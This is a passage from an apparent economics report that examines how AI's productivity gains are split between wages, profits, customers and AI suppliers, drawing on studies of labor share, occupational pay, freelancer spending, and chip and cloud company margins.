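| AI helps a new hire take over her clients quickly | $95,000 | $97,000 | $96,000 |
| Other firms cut back on hiring accountants | $85,000 | $95,000 | $90,000 |

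If only one firm has AI, that firm keeps the whole gain, because anyone who replaced a worker there could use the same software. A worker gets a raise when other firms want her more. Her pay falls if AI makes her easier to replace, and tools that help novices catch up with experts have this drawback.

Competition for clients can also limit her raise. Other firms will offer her $115,000 only if the extra work is worth $20,000 to them. If they cut their fees until the extra work is worth only $5,000, their offers will rise only to $100,000, and clients will get the other $15,000 through lower fees.

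A firm may be able to replace a worker with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) models AI that learns from workers and displaces them if they and the firm can't agree on new pay. With settings that match the US economy, productivity triples and employment falls by 23%, with half of that drop occurring within five years. The model has several possible long-run outcomes, so these numbers are better as an illustration than a forecast.

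In the task model, automation lowers the labor share even when employers have no power to set wages. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, therefore goes too far when it argues that this power is the real problem and that technology by itself has little effect on who gets the gains. Still, workers with weak bargaining power can miss out on raises they would otherwise have received.

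### The 29-cent estimate

Economists Makridis and Johnston estimate that American workers receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output that AI generates. They summarized the work in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication.

The researchers used government records covering more than 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. To measure exposure to AI, they scored occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then applied the scores to each industry's pre-pandemic mix of occupations in each state. The oil industry's exposure differs between Texas and Oklahoma, for example, because it employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers in each. The researchers then compared growth in industry-state combinations with more and less exposure, after removing changes that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year.

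By 2024, a state-level industry that was one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 10% more output, 3.9% more jobs and a 4.8% larger wage bill. The table applies these figures to an industry that starts with 100 units of output and pays 60% of it to workers, the share Makridis and Johnston assume.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Total wages | 60 | 62.9 | +4.8% |
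| Output left after wages | 40 | 47.1 | +18% |
| Jobs | 100 | 103.9 | +3.9% |
| Output per job | 1.00 | 1.059 | +5.9% |
| Wages per job | 0.600 | 0.605 | +0.9% |

Workers get 2.9 of the 10 extra units, or 29 cents of each extra dollar, compared with the 60 cents they would have gotten at their average share. The labor share therefore falls from 60% to about 57%. Makridis and Johnston put the fall at five percentage points, but their figures imply a fall of 2.8 points, or about 5 percent.

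Most of the 29 cents pays for additional jobs rather than raises. Output per job rises by 5.9% and pay per job by 0.9%, a pass-through of about 15%, compared with 2% to 7% in the Danish data. Using a separate household survey, Makridis and Johnston found hourly wages rose by 1.0% to 1.1%, with gains of 1.4% for college graduates and 0.46% for other workers. Part of the increase came from people moving into better-paid occupations.

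The extra jobs appeared mainly in states where people had changed jobs often before AI arrived. In states with low turnover, employment didn't grow and wages rose less. This fits the bargaining example, since people who can easily move can claim more of the gain. Employment rose by about 4% with AI that needs a human collaborator, but with AI that can work alone, it did not change detectably and total wages fell slightly.

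The figure of 29 cents is rough. The abstract of the working paper *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) gives the rise in output as 7%, not 10%. With the same wage growth, workers would then get 41 cents. With a 10% rise and the mid-2026 national labor share of 52.8% instead of 60%, they would get 25 cents. All three figures are well below labor's average share.

The other 71 cents is what remains after wages. Makridis and Johnston call it profit, but firms have to spend some of it replacing aging computers and software.

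### Whether AI produced these gains

The gains began in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, but Makridis and Johnston say businesses already had generative AI, including GitHub Copilot for programming and Jasper for marketing copy. They add that venture capital investment in AI start-ups more than doubled in 2021.

These early tools are unlikely to have had such large effects. Copilot was only a limited preview until mid-2022, and investment in start-ups reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' use. Iscenko and Curto Millet put adoption among large businesses at just 12% even in the third quarter of 2025.

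The effects also look too large. A 10% difference in output by 2024 would be several times the share of working hours that AI later saved Americans, which was 1% to 2% in the surveys Meng and Chen used. Better products or new firms could also raise output, but they would have to raise it a great deal to explain the gap.

The pandemic is a plausible alternative explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that AI exposure may be a proxy for other differences between occupations, such as how easily people can work from home. Controlling for statewide and industrywide changes reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A state software industry made up mostly of programmers may have done better in 2021 than one with more sales and office staff, regardless of AI.

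Some of the growth may also have come from business that firms in other states lost. If Texas firms win customers from Oklahoma firms, the gap between the two states widens without any increase in national output.

*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a follow-up by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, used workers' and employers' reports of AI use in 2025 and 2026 instead of estimates of exposure. At the state level, industries where more workers reported frequent use had grown faster since 2020. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers used employers' reports, which were available only for whole industries. They call the results descriptive, not causal. Businesses that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI later.

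Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. The 29-cent estimate is therefore better evidence of how office-heavy industries divided their growth after the pandemic than of how firms divide gains from AI. Makridis and Johnston say their figures probably understate AI's effects since 2024 because the technology has improved so much. They may be right about output, but we still don't know from this whether workers' share of the gain has changed.

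### Pay and job changes in exposed occupations

Total pay in an industry can rise while pay in some of its occupations falls behind. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations within US industries that rely on knowledge work, including finance, information and professional services. It reports results for occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure relative to those at the 10th.

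In a government wage survey, median real hourly pay in occupations more exposed to AI had fallen 4.9% relative to less exposed ones by 2025. Employment did not change detectably. In data from Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés and job advertisements, relative pay had fallen by mid-2026 by 8.7% in advertisements and by 10.8% for people starting new positions. The drop was about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones. Relative pay also fell for junior staff over 40, so the decline was not limited to young workers.

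Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to change employers. The share moving directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. They were no more likely to drop out of work for long periods, which suggests that they stayed in their jobs because they had fewer good offers.

Employers can hold down pay more easily when fewer people will quit over it. Across the whole sample, a 1% increase in pay reduced departures by about 2.3%. After ChatGPT's release, this response weakened among highly exposed workers but changed little among the least exposed. In a standard model of employer power,

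pay = value of the worker's output × e ÷ (1 + e)

where e is the percentage by which a firm's workforce would eventually grow if it paid 1% more. Higher pay attracts people as well as keeping them, so economists often assume that e is twice the effect on departures. Here that makes e about 4.5, and workers earn 82% of the value of what they produce. If the response weakened by a fifth, they would earn 78%. That is a pay cut of about 4% for someone whose productivity has not changed.

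This conflicts with the rising earnings that Chen and colleagues found in exposed occupations and with the ADP payroll records, where starting pay had no obvious link to exposure. The ADP records deserve more weight on starting pay than Revelio's figures, because Revelio estimates many salaries from details such as job title and location. The 4.9% decline is harder to dismiss because it comes from a survey of actual wages, and the results held up when Azar and colleagues accounted for remote work and shocks to particular industries. But they can't fully separate an increase in employers' power from a fall in demand for the work.

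### Replacing freelancers

Freelancers have less protection than employees because a client can stop using them without firing anyone. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines what businesses spent on freelancers and AI between 2021 and 2025. Stevens works for Ramp, which processes card payments and bills for businesses. The study uses Ramp's records of payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic.

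The sample is narrow because it contains only firms that already used Ramp in 2021 and hired freelancers through these marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The main analysis also leaves out firms that had largely stopped spending through Ramp by late 2025. More than half of the businesses that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

Stevens compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelancers. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut freelancers' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and raised AI's share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less on freelancers, and that firms that had relied on freelancers somewhat less spent $0.30 more. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two. Dividing 0.8 by 15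 gives about $0.05, which is closer than $0.03 to the paper's claim that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper.

That range includes the break-even point for wages in the simplest task model. With capital fixed, automating a task raises the average wage only if AI does it for less than about 19% of a worker's cost. Automating one more task in a hundred would raise the average wage by about 1.8% if AI costs $0.03 per dollar of a worker's cost, and lower it by about 0.5% if AI costs $0.30.

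The lower figure also excludes spending on AI from Google, Microsoft or Meta, which Stevens couldn't identify, and the time employees spend instructing AI and checking its work. Suppose a firm replaces $100,000 worth of freelance work with $3,000 worth of AI, and an employee who costs $50 an hour spends 400 hours managing it. The total cost is then $23,000, or 23% of the cost of the freelance work, which is above the 19% threshold.

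The records also don't show that AI did the freelancers' work. A firm that spent heavily on freelancers in early 2022 may have been in the middle of a project that later ended, and Stevens acknowledges that spending at these firms was already falling before ChatGPT. If half the 15-point drop would have happened without AI, the ratio based on Stevens's reported changes would double to about $0.11.

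The client firm received the saving first, whatever the correct figure is. The data don't show whether it then kept the money, raised its employees' pay or cut its prices.

### What employers plan to do with the gains

For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) emailed a survey about future plans to more than 80,000 addresses from the official register of German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers first guessed what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen three-quarters of them government estimates for some or all of the occupations. The estimates ranged from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks.

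Most advisers had guessed too low. Seeing the official figures led them to expect faster growth in revenue and profit over the next few years, but almost no extra growth in wages. They did not change their hiring and firing plans or the number of jobs they advertised.

A fee schedule largely fixes what German tax advisers can charge, so the expected revenue has to come mainly from serving more clients, and existing clients would see little of the gain through lower prices. Firms did not expect to pay tax clerks more, which is more surprising because clerks had been in short supply for years.

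The firms may be wrong about wages. Each adviser answered for one firm, but if every firm wants to serve more clients, they may hire clerks away from each other. Pay would then rise even though no firm had planned it. The official figures also cover automation by any existing software, so they aren't specifically about generative AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives in the United States, most of them chief financial officers. More than half the companies had invested in AI. The executives reported productivity gains, largest in finance and highly skilled services, and little overall job loss in the near term. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected to grow modestly.

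Executives perceived larger gains from AI than Baslandze and colleagues could measure. The researchers think this is probably because revenue takes time to arrive. If so, some firms do not yet have the money that workers might ask them to share. Alternatively, executives may overestimate the gains.

In a column for the Japanese research institute RIETI, the researchers say they asked how AI had changed employment, revenue, productivity and capital. Those answers can't show how firms divided the gains between pay and profit. The productivity measure is based on revenue, so a company that raised its prices could look more productive without producing more.

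### The part that reaches customers

None of these studies measured how much of the gain customers received through lower prices. Makridis and Johnston's method would miss much of it, even if it were large, because their comparison removes changes that affect a whole industry. For example, it would remove the effect if AI led accounting firms across the country to cut their fees by 9%. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no line item for AI's economic impact, so national statistics don't fill the gap either.

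In *Economic Outlook*, the economist Gad Levanon expects some savings to lower prices eventually, perhaps first in business services such as legal work, design and customer support. Most customers for these services are other companies, which then divide their own savings between profits, pay and lower prices. If a law firm passes half of its savings on to a supermarket, and the supermarket passes half of that on to shoppers, the shoppers get 25 cents of each dollar the law firm saved.

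## Why labor's share of national income has fallen, and AI's part in it

Labor's share of national income fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share would fall if firms across the country kept most of the gains from AI, but most of the decline so far came before businesses could buy generative AI.

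The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of US output. In his November speech, Barr said labor's share stayed between 60% and 65% after World War II and began to fall in 2001, EconoTimes reported. The share fell from an average of about 63% in 2000 to 56.0% by the end of 2011, according to figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2017.

| Date | Labor share | Change since previous row (percentage points) |
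|---|---|---|
| 2000 (average) | 63.2% | |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 56.3% | −6.9 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 54.4% | −1.9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.0% | −0.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | −1.0 |

The first row comes from the 2017 figures. The other rows are percentages converted from an index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*, using the Bureau's January 2026 editions for 2019 and 2023. Combining old and new figures probably does little harm here, because labor's share at the end of 1960 is 66.4% in the 2017 figures and 66.2% in a chart of current data in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

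The choice of starting year matters more. During the dot-com boom, the share rose from 60.4% in mid-1997 to 64.3% in early 2001. Measured from 1997, the fall to date is about 7 points instead of 10. The dot-com years also show that a technology boom can raise labor's share for a while.

### A smaller share and slightly higher pay

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, average hourly pay, including benefits, rose 4.5%, while consumer prices rose about 3.5%. Workers' real hourly pay therefore rose 1.0% on average, even though their share of income fell from about 53.9% to 53.0%.

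The share fell because pay did not keep up with the value of what workers produced. That value depends on output per hour and on the prices businesses get for their output:

change in labor share ≈ pay growth − productivity growth − growth in business prices

For this period, that is 4.5% − 2.1% − 4.1%, or −1.7%. (The published index gives −1.6% because of rounding.) About two-thirds of the fall came from productivity growing faster than real pay, and the rest came from business prices rising faster than consumer prices.

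Wolfers calculates in Platypus Economics that one percentage point of national income is about $300 billion a year, or nearly $2,000 per worker, so a five-point fall in labor's share costs the average worker about $10,000 a year. This assumes that output would have been the same without the fall. If automation caused part of the fall, it probably also raised output, which would make the true loss smaller.

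### Problems with the measurements

Subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete equipment from output can change the trend in labor's share as well as its level. Suppose a country produces $100 of output, pays workers $60 and spends $10 replacing equipment. Labor's share is 60% of gross output and 67% of what remains after replacement costs. If the country switches to software and computers that need replacing sooner, wages might fall to $58 and replacement costs rise to $13. The gross share drops two points, but the net share is still 67%.

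The Heritage Foundation's *Labor’s Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* used this correction to argue that workers had consistently earned about two-thirds of businesses' net income, except around the dot-com boom. That argument is now harder to make, because Wolfers puts the net share at 64.3% and finds that it too is historically low. The correction will still matter for AI, because data center chips lose value quickly.

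A second problem is that some business owners can choose whether to call their income wages or profits. Suppose a consultant who owns her firm pays herself a salary of $300,000. If she reorganizes the firm as an S-corporation, whose profits are taxed as the owner's personal income, she can often save tax by taking half of that money as profit instead. The measured labor share falls, even though she does the same work for the same money. Wolfers cites research by the economists Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick, who found that such relabeling, along with changes in how businesses are legally organized, explains about a third of the measured decline over recent decades. If that fraction applied to the whole fall since 2000, about 7 of the 10 points would be a real decline.

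The newest figures also change often. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9%, then lowered it to 52.8% in September. The 52.8% figure was widely reported as a record low, but the November index implies about 53.4% for that quarter. The same revisions turned a 0.1% fall in real hourly pay over the year to that quarter into a 1.1% rise. The 53.0% figure is also preliminary, and the Bureau plans to revise it on December 8, 2026.

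Older figures can change too. In 2017, the Bureau reported that the share had recovered from 56.0% to 58.4% by late 2016. In the current data, the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, which suggests that revisions have removed much of that recovery.

The Commerce Department publishes a separate measure, which divides employees' pay by the income of the whole economy. It fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. The measure leaves out everything the self-employed earn from their own work, so labor as a whole probably still receives more than half. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* lists the same measure at 53.4% in 2019 and 52.2% in 2022. More of the decline is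 therefore recent on this measure, though later revisions may have changed the older figures.

### Causes older than generative AI

One explanation is that large firms, which spend less on staff per dollar of sales, have taken over more of the economy. Once a restaurant chain has paid for its ordering software, logistics and advertising, it can increase sales much faster than payroll. Suppose small restaurants pay workers 70% of their value added and chains pay 50%. If chains grow from 30% of the industry to 50%, the industry's labor share falls from 64% to 60%, even though no restaurant has changed how it divides its income. Wolfers reports that Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo found a similar pattern in manufacturing and retail.

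AI could add to the fall in labor's share. In Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, Daco says the share could keep falling as long as the gains go to a limited number of firms. He adds that large firms capture the first gains in almost every technological revolution. Roytburg points out that cheaper software then spread quickly through the economy in the 1990s and wages rose, but she sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable.

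Automation that predates AI is another likely cause. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) cites an estimate by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that cheaper computers and other equipment explain about half of the worldwide decline in labor's share since the 1980s. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are too low for cheaper equipment to have that effect by itself, but machines that take over people's tasks would reduce labor's share even if that elasticity is low.

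Many accounts, including one in GDN Online, also attribute the decline to globalization and weaker unions. The US share had already fallen by about two points in 2001 before China joined the World Trade Organization that December, so the timing fits trade less well than it first seems. Trade also doesn't easily explain why labor's share fell in most countries at once, because a factory that leaves one country usually opens in another.

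Unions had been losing members for decades by 2000, yet labor's share that year was almost as high as in 1980. Union decline alone therefore can't explain why the share began to fall when it did, but it may have left workers less able to claim their part of later gains.

These causes overlap, so their contributions cannot simply be added up. Large firms often grow by automating, for example, and an employer who can move production abroad has less to fear from a union.

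The pandemic may have brought a further change. Phillips writes that employers briefly had to compete for workers, but that labor's bargaining position has worsened markedly since. He quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that nonfinancial companies have earned an unusually high return on capital since the pandemic. Faster depreciation alone wouldn't produce such a high return, because it raises companies' costs along with their gross income.

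### How much AI could have contributed since 2023

Labor's share has fallen 10 points since 2000, almost 9 of them before OpenAI released its business version of ChatGPT in August 2023. Generative AI could have contributed only to the last 1.4 points, about a seventh of the total.

Even this last part of the decline doesn't look like the gradual spread of a new technology. Between the third quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the share fell only 0.4 points, which is within the usual range of revisions. It then fell a full point in six months.

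Most of that sudden drop came in the second quarter of 2026, when business prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and hourly pay at 4.0%. Oil, which was driving up inflation at the time, is probably part of the reason. An oil company that sells the same number of barrels at a higher price takes in more money without needing more workers.

The third-quarter data look more like the effect of automation. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and real hourly pay at 1.1%, while business prices rose only 2.0%. But these are preliminary figures for a single quarter, and annual productivity growth has slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% over the latest four quarters. The slowdown makes it less likely that AI is already saving businesses much money, although automation that saves little can still lower labor's share.

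The time savings of 1.4% to 2.2% in Meng and Chen's survey data give a rough upper limit on AI's effect. If AI had completely taken over that much of people's work, labor's share would fall by the same percentage in the simplest task model, which is 0.8 to 1.2 points from a starting share of 54%. AI could therefore account for most of the fall since 2023, but only about a tenth of the fall since 2000.

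The effect of displacement is probably well below that limit. Most Danish workers who saved time with chatbots spent it on other tasks, so their employers were still paying for those hours.

Comparing industries would provide better evidence than the national total. If AI is displacing workers, labor's share should fall further in industries that use it heavily, such as software and accounting, than in similar ones that don't. The difference should appear after firms adopt AI and remain after subtracting depreciation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labor shares by industry. Makridis and Johnston's 29-cent estimate comes from such a comparison, but the gap they found dates from 2021, when few firms had generative AI.

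Researchers would also need to measure labor's share within the firms that use AI, because AI can lower the national share without replacing any workers. This would happen if it made chip designers and cloud companies, which have high profits and relatively small payrolls, a larger part of the economy.

### Why studies of Europe and China disagree

Minniti and colleagues examined 273 European regions from 2000 to 2017, when AI meant technologies such as image recognition, speech recognition and product recommendations. They counted each region's AI patents per worker and tested whether labor's share of income fell as those patents accumulated. They accounted for changes affecting all regions in a given year and, in their fuller comparisons, for productivity, equipment, research spending and other patents.

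Minniti, Prettner and colleagues report that each doubling of AI patents per worker lowered labor's share by 0.5% to 1.6%. These are percentages of the share itself, so a 1.6% fall from the average of 52% is about 0.8 percentage points. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, the researchers' own summary, mistakenly calls them percentage points. The figures are also slightly too high. Under the formula the researchers estimated, the largest fall from doubling patents per worker is 1.1%, because the share is multiplied by 2^(−0.016).

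Other digital patents, such as those for telecommunications, were associated with a higher labor share. AI patents were linked to somewhat larger losses for workers with medium or high education than for those with little education. The more educated groups kept their share of jobs, so the researchers conclude that their losses came mainly from lower pay. In later work, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) estimate that AI innovation lowered the cost of employing high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7%.

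Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the average European labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 points over the whole period. This total is doubtful because they multiplied their results by the absolute increase in patents per worker, which is tiny, instead of the percentage increase. If patents per worker had grown eightfold, for example, their largest estimate would imply a fall of 1.7 points.

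Patents also record where companies invent AI, which may not be where people use it. If a company in Munich licenses speech recognition software to call centers in Spain, the profits may appear in Munich and the lost wages in Spain. Part of the European result could therefore reflect the profits of successful inventors.

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, by Zhu, Chen and Zhang, found that labor's share rose at Chinese companies that used more AI. The study covers companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2008 to 2022, with 34,105 annual observations. It measures AI use by how often 221 AI-related terms appear in the part of each annual report where managers discuss the business. It defines labor's share as payroll divided by revenue, a ratio that averages only 13% because revenue also covers materials and other purchases.

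Zhu and colleagues measure AI use on a logarithmic scale based on the number of times AI is mentioned. Their estimates imply that going from no mentions to the highest score in their data, 4.5, would raise labor's share by only about 1 percentage point. Doubling the number of mentions would raise it by less than 0.2 percentage points. The increase they report, 2.3 percentage points or 17% of the average share, is for a 10-point rise in AI use, which is more than twice the highest score in their data.

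The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The result stayed positive when the researchers counted AI patents instead of words, and when they divided payroll by value added instead of revenue, so these differences in measurement don't explain why the Chinese and European results conflict.

How the companies used AI may explain part of the conflict. The Chinese companies with more mentions of AI hired more technical and research staff, and they did not detectably reduce the number of workers in production, sales and finance. Companies often need to hire engineers to build and install an AI system before it can replace anyone, so a study that ends in 2022 might capture the hiring but miss any later job losses.

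Another reason is that a company can raise its own labor share while lowering the country's. Suppose two companies each have $100 million in revenue. One spends 13% of it on payroll and the other 20%, so together they spend 16.5%. The first adopts AI, hires engineers and raises its payroll to 14% of revenue. It also takes $50 million in revenue from the second, which still spends 20% of what remains on payroll. Labor's share hasn't fallen at either company, but their combined share has dropped to 15.5%.

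## Who earns the money spent on AI

When a law firm pays for AI software that reviews contracts, much of the money goes to companies the firm has never dealt with. The software seller usually rents a model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer rents computers from a cloud provider, which fills its data centers with chips that other companies design and make. Each company pays its own staff and suppliers and keeps the rest as profit.

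Companies further from the customer currently have much higher profit margins. The table compares four companies' latest quarterly results. Amazon (2026) and NVIDIA published their own figures. Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and SK hynix's come from *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

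| Company | Main product | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud computing | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |
| NVIDIA | AI chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK hynix | Memory chips | about $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |

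Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, before interest and tax. Not all of this revenue comes from AI. AWS also hosts ordinary websites, for example, and SK hynix's memory goes into many kinds of computers.

### Following $100 from a law firm

Suppose the law firm pays $100 and the software seller spends half of it on a model. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. At that rate, the developer pays $29 of its $50 to cloud providers. A cloud provider with AWS's margin keeps $11 of that as operating profit. If it spends $10 on NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA keeps $6.70, and if $1 of NVIDIA's costs is for memory, a supplier like SK hynix keeps 80 cents. Together, these suppliers make nearly $19 in operating profit from the $29 spent on computing, while the developer loses about $1.70.

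The software seller's half, the $10 and the $1 are guesses, so the total is a rough estimate. Cloud providers that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon, keep some of the money that would otherwise go to NVIDIA.

Anthropic's loss is partly due to an unusual expense, $2.0 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about 8% of revenue.

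Sacra points out that Anthropic's spending on computing covers more than answering customers' requests. A developer can make money on every answer it sells and spend all of it on training the next model. Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and 57 cents in the same months of 2026.

Electricity suppliers probably receive a small part of the $100. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, lasts five years and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $5,300 over its life, or 12% of the combined cost of the chip and electricity.

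Other people may also pay for the electricity that data centers use. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that data centers can raise electricity prices when demand grows faster than the local grid. Ohio has introduced special rates for data centers so that they bear more of the financial risk of expanding the grid.

### Investors are paying part of the bill

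AI suppliers currently receive much more money than final customers spend. NVIDIA's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in one quarter, more than six times Anthropic's total revenue. Amazon spent $75.9 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, over four times AWS's operating profit, according to a Chinese-language account of its call with investors (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Over the past year, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than its operations brought in.

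Cloud providers and investors spend this money because they expect customers to pay much more later. That expectation has already made some owners richer. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, including $65 billion of new money. Existing shares gained about $520 billion in value in under four months. The company's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion.

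Cloud providers also gain as shareholders in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter. That is almost as much as AWS's operating profit in the third quarter, but it is mostly on paper and could reverse.

Anthropic has promised much of its future revenue to suppliers, committing to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. Google's cloud business will receive about $121.3 billion of the total, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If demand for AI disappoints, Anthropic will still owe this money, and its suppliers will lose only if it cannot pay.

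### What the suppliers' employees receive

NVIDIA's operating expenses, which cover most of its engineers' pay, were $9.2 billion in the quarter. Even if all of that were pay, it would be only about 11% of pay and operating profit combined, compared with labor's 53% share across American businesses. NVIDIA's growth therefore lowers the national labor share.

Staff at AI companies also receive shares. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable donations, was 15%. The gap between this adjusted profit and its actual loss implies that it gave employees roughly $1.1 billion in shares in one quarter.

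Employees who keep their shares can gain far more as owners than they earned in salary. In February, Anthropic let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $350 billion. An employee who kept $1 million of shares would have had roughly $2.4 million by May. In Jackson and Kanik's model, people who build AI gain through higher wages, but in practice some of their gains come from owning part of the company.

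### Why scarce chips are so profitable

Competition pushes prices down toward costs, but the supplier of a scarce input can still raise those costs. If ten developers compete to sell AI and all need the same memory chips, they also bid against each other for the chips. The memory maker can then collect much of what the developers would have kept.

SK hynix's managers told investors that customers want more than twice as much as the company can supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese-language report. They said its main memory products were effectively sold out through 2029, and they expect the shortage to last through 2030 because new factories take years to build and advanced chips are becoming harder to make. The company's revenue was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier, and its operating profit was 7.3 times as high.

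Anthropic is a buyer in such a shortage. It attributes its operating loss mainly to the donation charges and to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts. If the short-term price was 50% higher, for example, buying the same computing under long-term contracts would have saved Anthropic $1.7 billion and turned the loss into a profit.

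Long-term contracts can protect buyers from sudden price increases, but they make suppliers' profits more secure. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually last five years, keep prices within an agreed range and require deposits.

High profits also attract competitors. Amazon says its own chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, and plans to sell them for use outside its data centers by the end of 2027. NVIDIA expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). More expensive memory may be one reason. If so, the money is moving from NVIDIA to memory suppliers rather than to customers.

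### The case that a few developers will dominate

Training a leading model costs a great deal upfront, but each additional answer costs little, so one large company can serve everyone more cheaply than two smaller ones. Suppose training costs $5 billion and producing a million tokens costs $2. A single developer that sells a quadrillion tokens (a billion batches of a million) has to charge $7 per million to cover both costs. If two developers each train a model and split the customers evenly, each has to charge $12.

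But once both models exist, each developer has already spent its $5 billion and gains by winning a customer at any price above $2. Both may therefore cut their prices until neither recovers the cost of training. High fixed costs can thus lead to very low prices for a while and later leave only a few companies in business.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among AI developers, but argue that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market in the future. The dangers they discuss include vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, and the market tipping toward a single leader.

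Marciniak describes how one company's lead over others could grow. A company with more computing power can train better models, which attract more customers, whose payments buy more computing power.

Vertical integration is already common. Google designs chips, runs data centers, develops models and can put them into its search engine and office software. It also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. Anthropic is building its own infrastructure and has started selling legal software. A company like Google, which has other sources of profit, could survive a price war more easily than a developer that sells only models.

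### How easily customers can switch

A developer with a lead can charge much more if its customers find it hard to leave. Companies adapt their data, security procedures and staff training to one supplier's products, and changing these is expensive. If switching would cost a firm $200,000, it has a financial reason to move only if a rival would save it more than that.

Changing only the model is often easier. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells contract review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered that market. Some buyers are also large enough to bargain, since five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

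Cloud providers make switching easier by offering competing models side by side. Amazon's Bedrock service sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most companies using several. Amazon would benefit from this because it could sell computing for all of those models.

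Even when buyers can choose among many models, other stages of the supply chain may not be competitive. Marciniak points out that models from different developers may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. If a law firm switches models, some of its spending may still go to NVIDIA.

### Falling prices

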